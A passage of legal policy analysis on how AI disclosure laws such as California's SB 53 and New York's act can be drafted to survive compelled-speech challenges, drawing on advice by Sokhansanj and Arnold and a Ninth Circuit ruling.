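In advice for legislators published by the Institute for Law & AI in June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold recommended that public disclosure laws require facts instead of judgments, and that those facts relate to an AI product and how people develop or use it. They also advised against making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. The Ninth Circuit drew much the same distinctions when it ruled on the climate laws five months later.

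SB 53 follows this advice in the basic release report and in much of the safety framework, but not in the risk summaries, where developers must make a judgment using the state's definition of catastrophe. A legislature could let developers use their own risk categories and explain separately how these relate to the state's. That would make reports harder to compare, and comparison is one of the main reasons for requiring them.

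A state that needs a developer's judgment should consider asking for it in confidence. Courts may still apply strict scrutiny, but a confidential filing avoids the objection that the state is forcing a company into a public debate. The legislature should also record why voluntary publication has failed and who will use each required item. California could not defend some of its earlier laws because it tried to gather that evidence after a company had sued.

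Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that when a badly designed law is defeated in court, the precedent may make better laws harder to defend. For example, California's content-moderation law has lost its clauses on hate speech and disinformation, but any developer that challenges SB 53 will cite the opinion on those clauses. New York still has time to apply the advice before its act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its office can write rules to implement the act, and could specify that a summary of test results, without any forecast, satisfies the duty to publish a risk summary.
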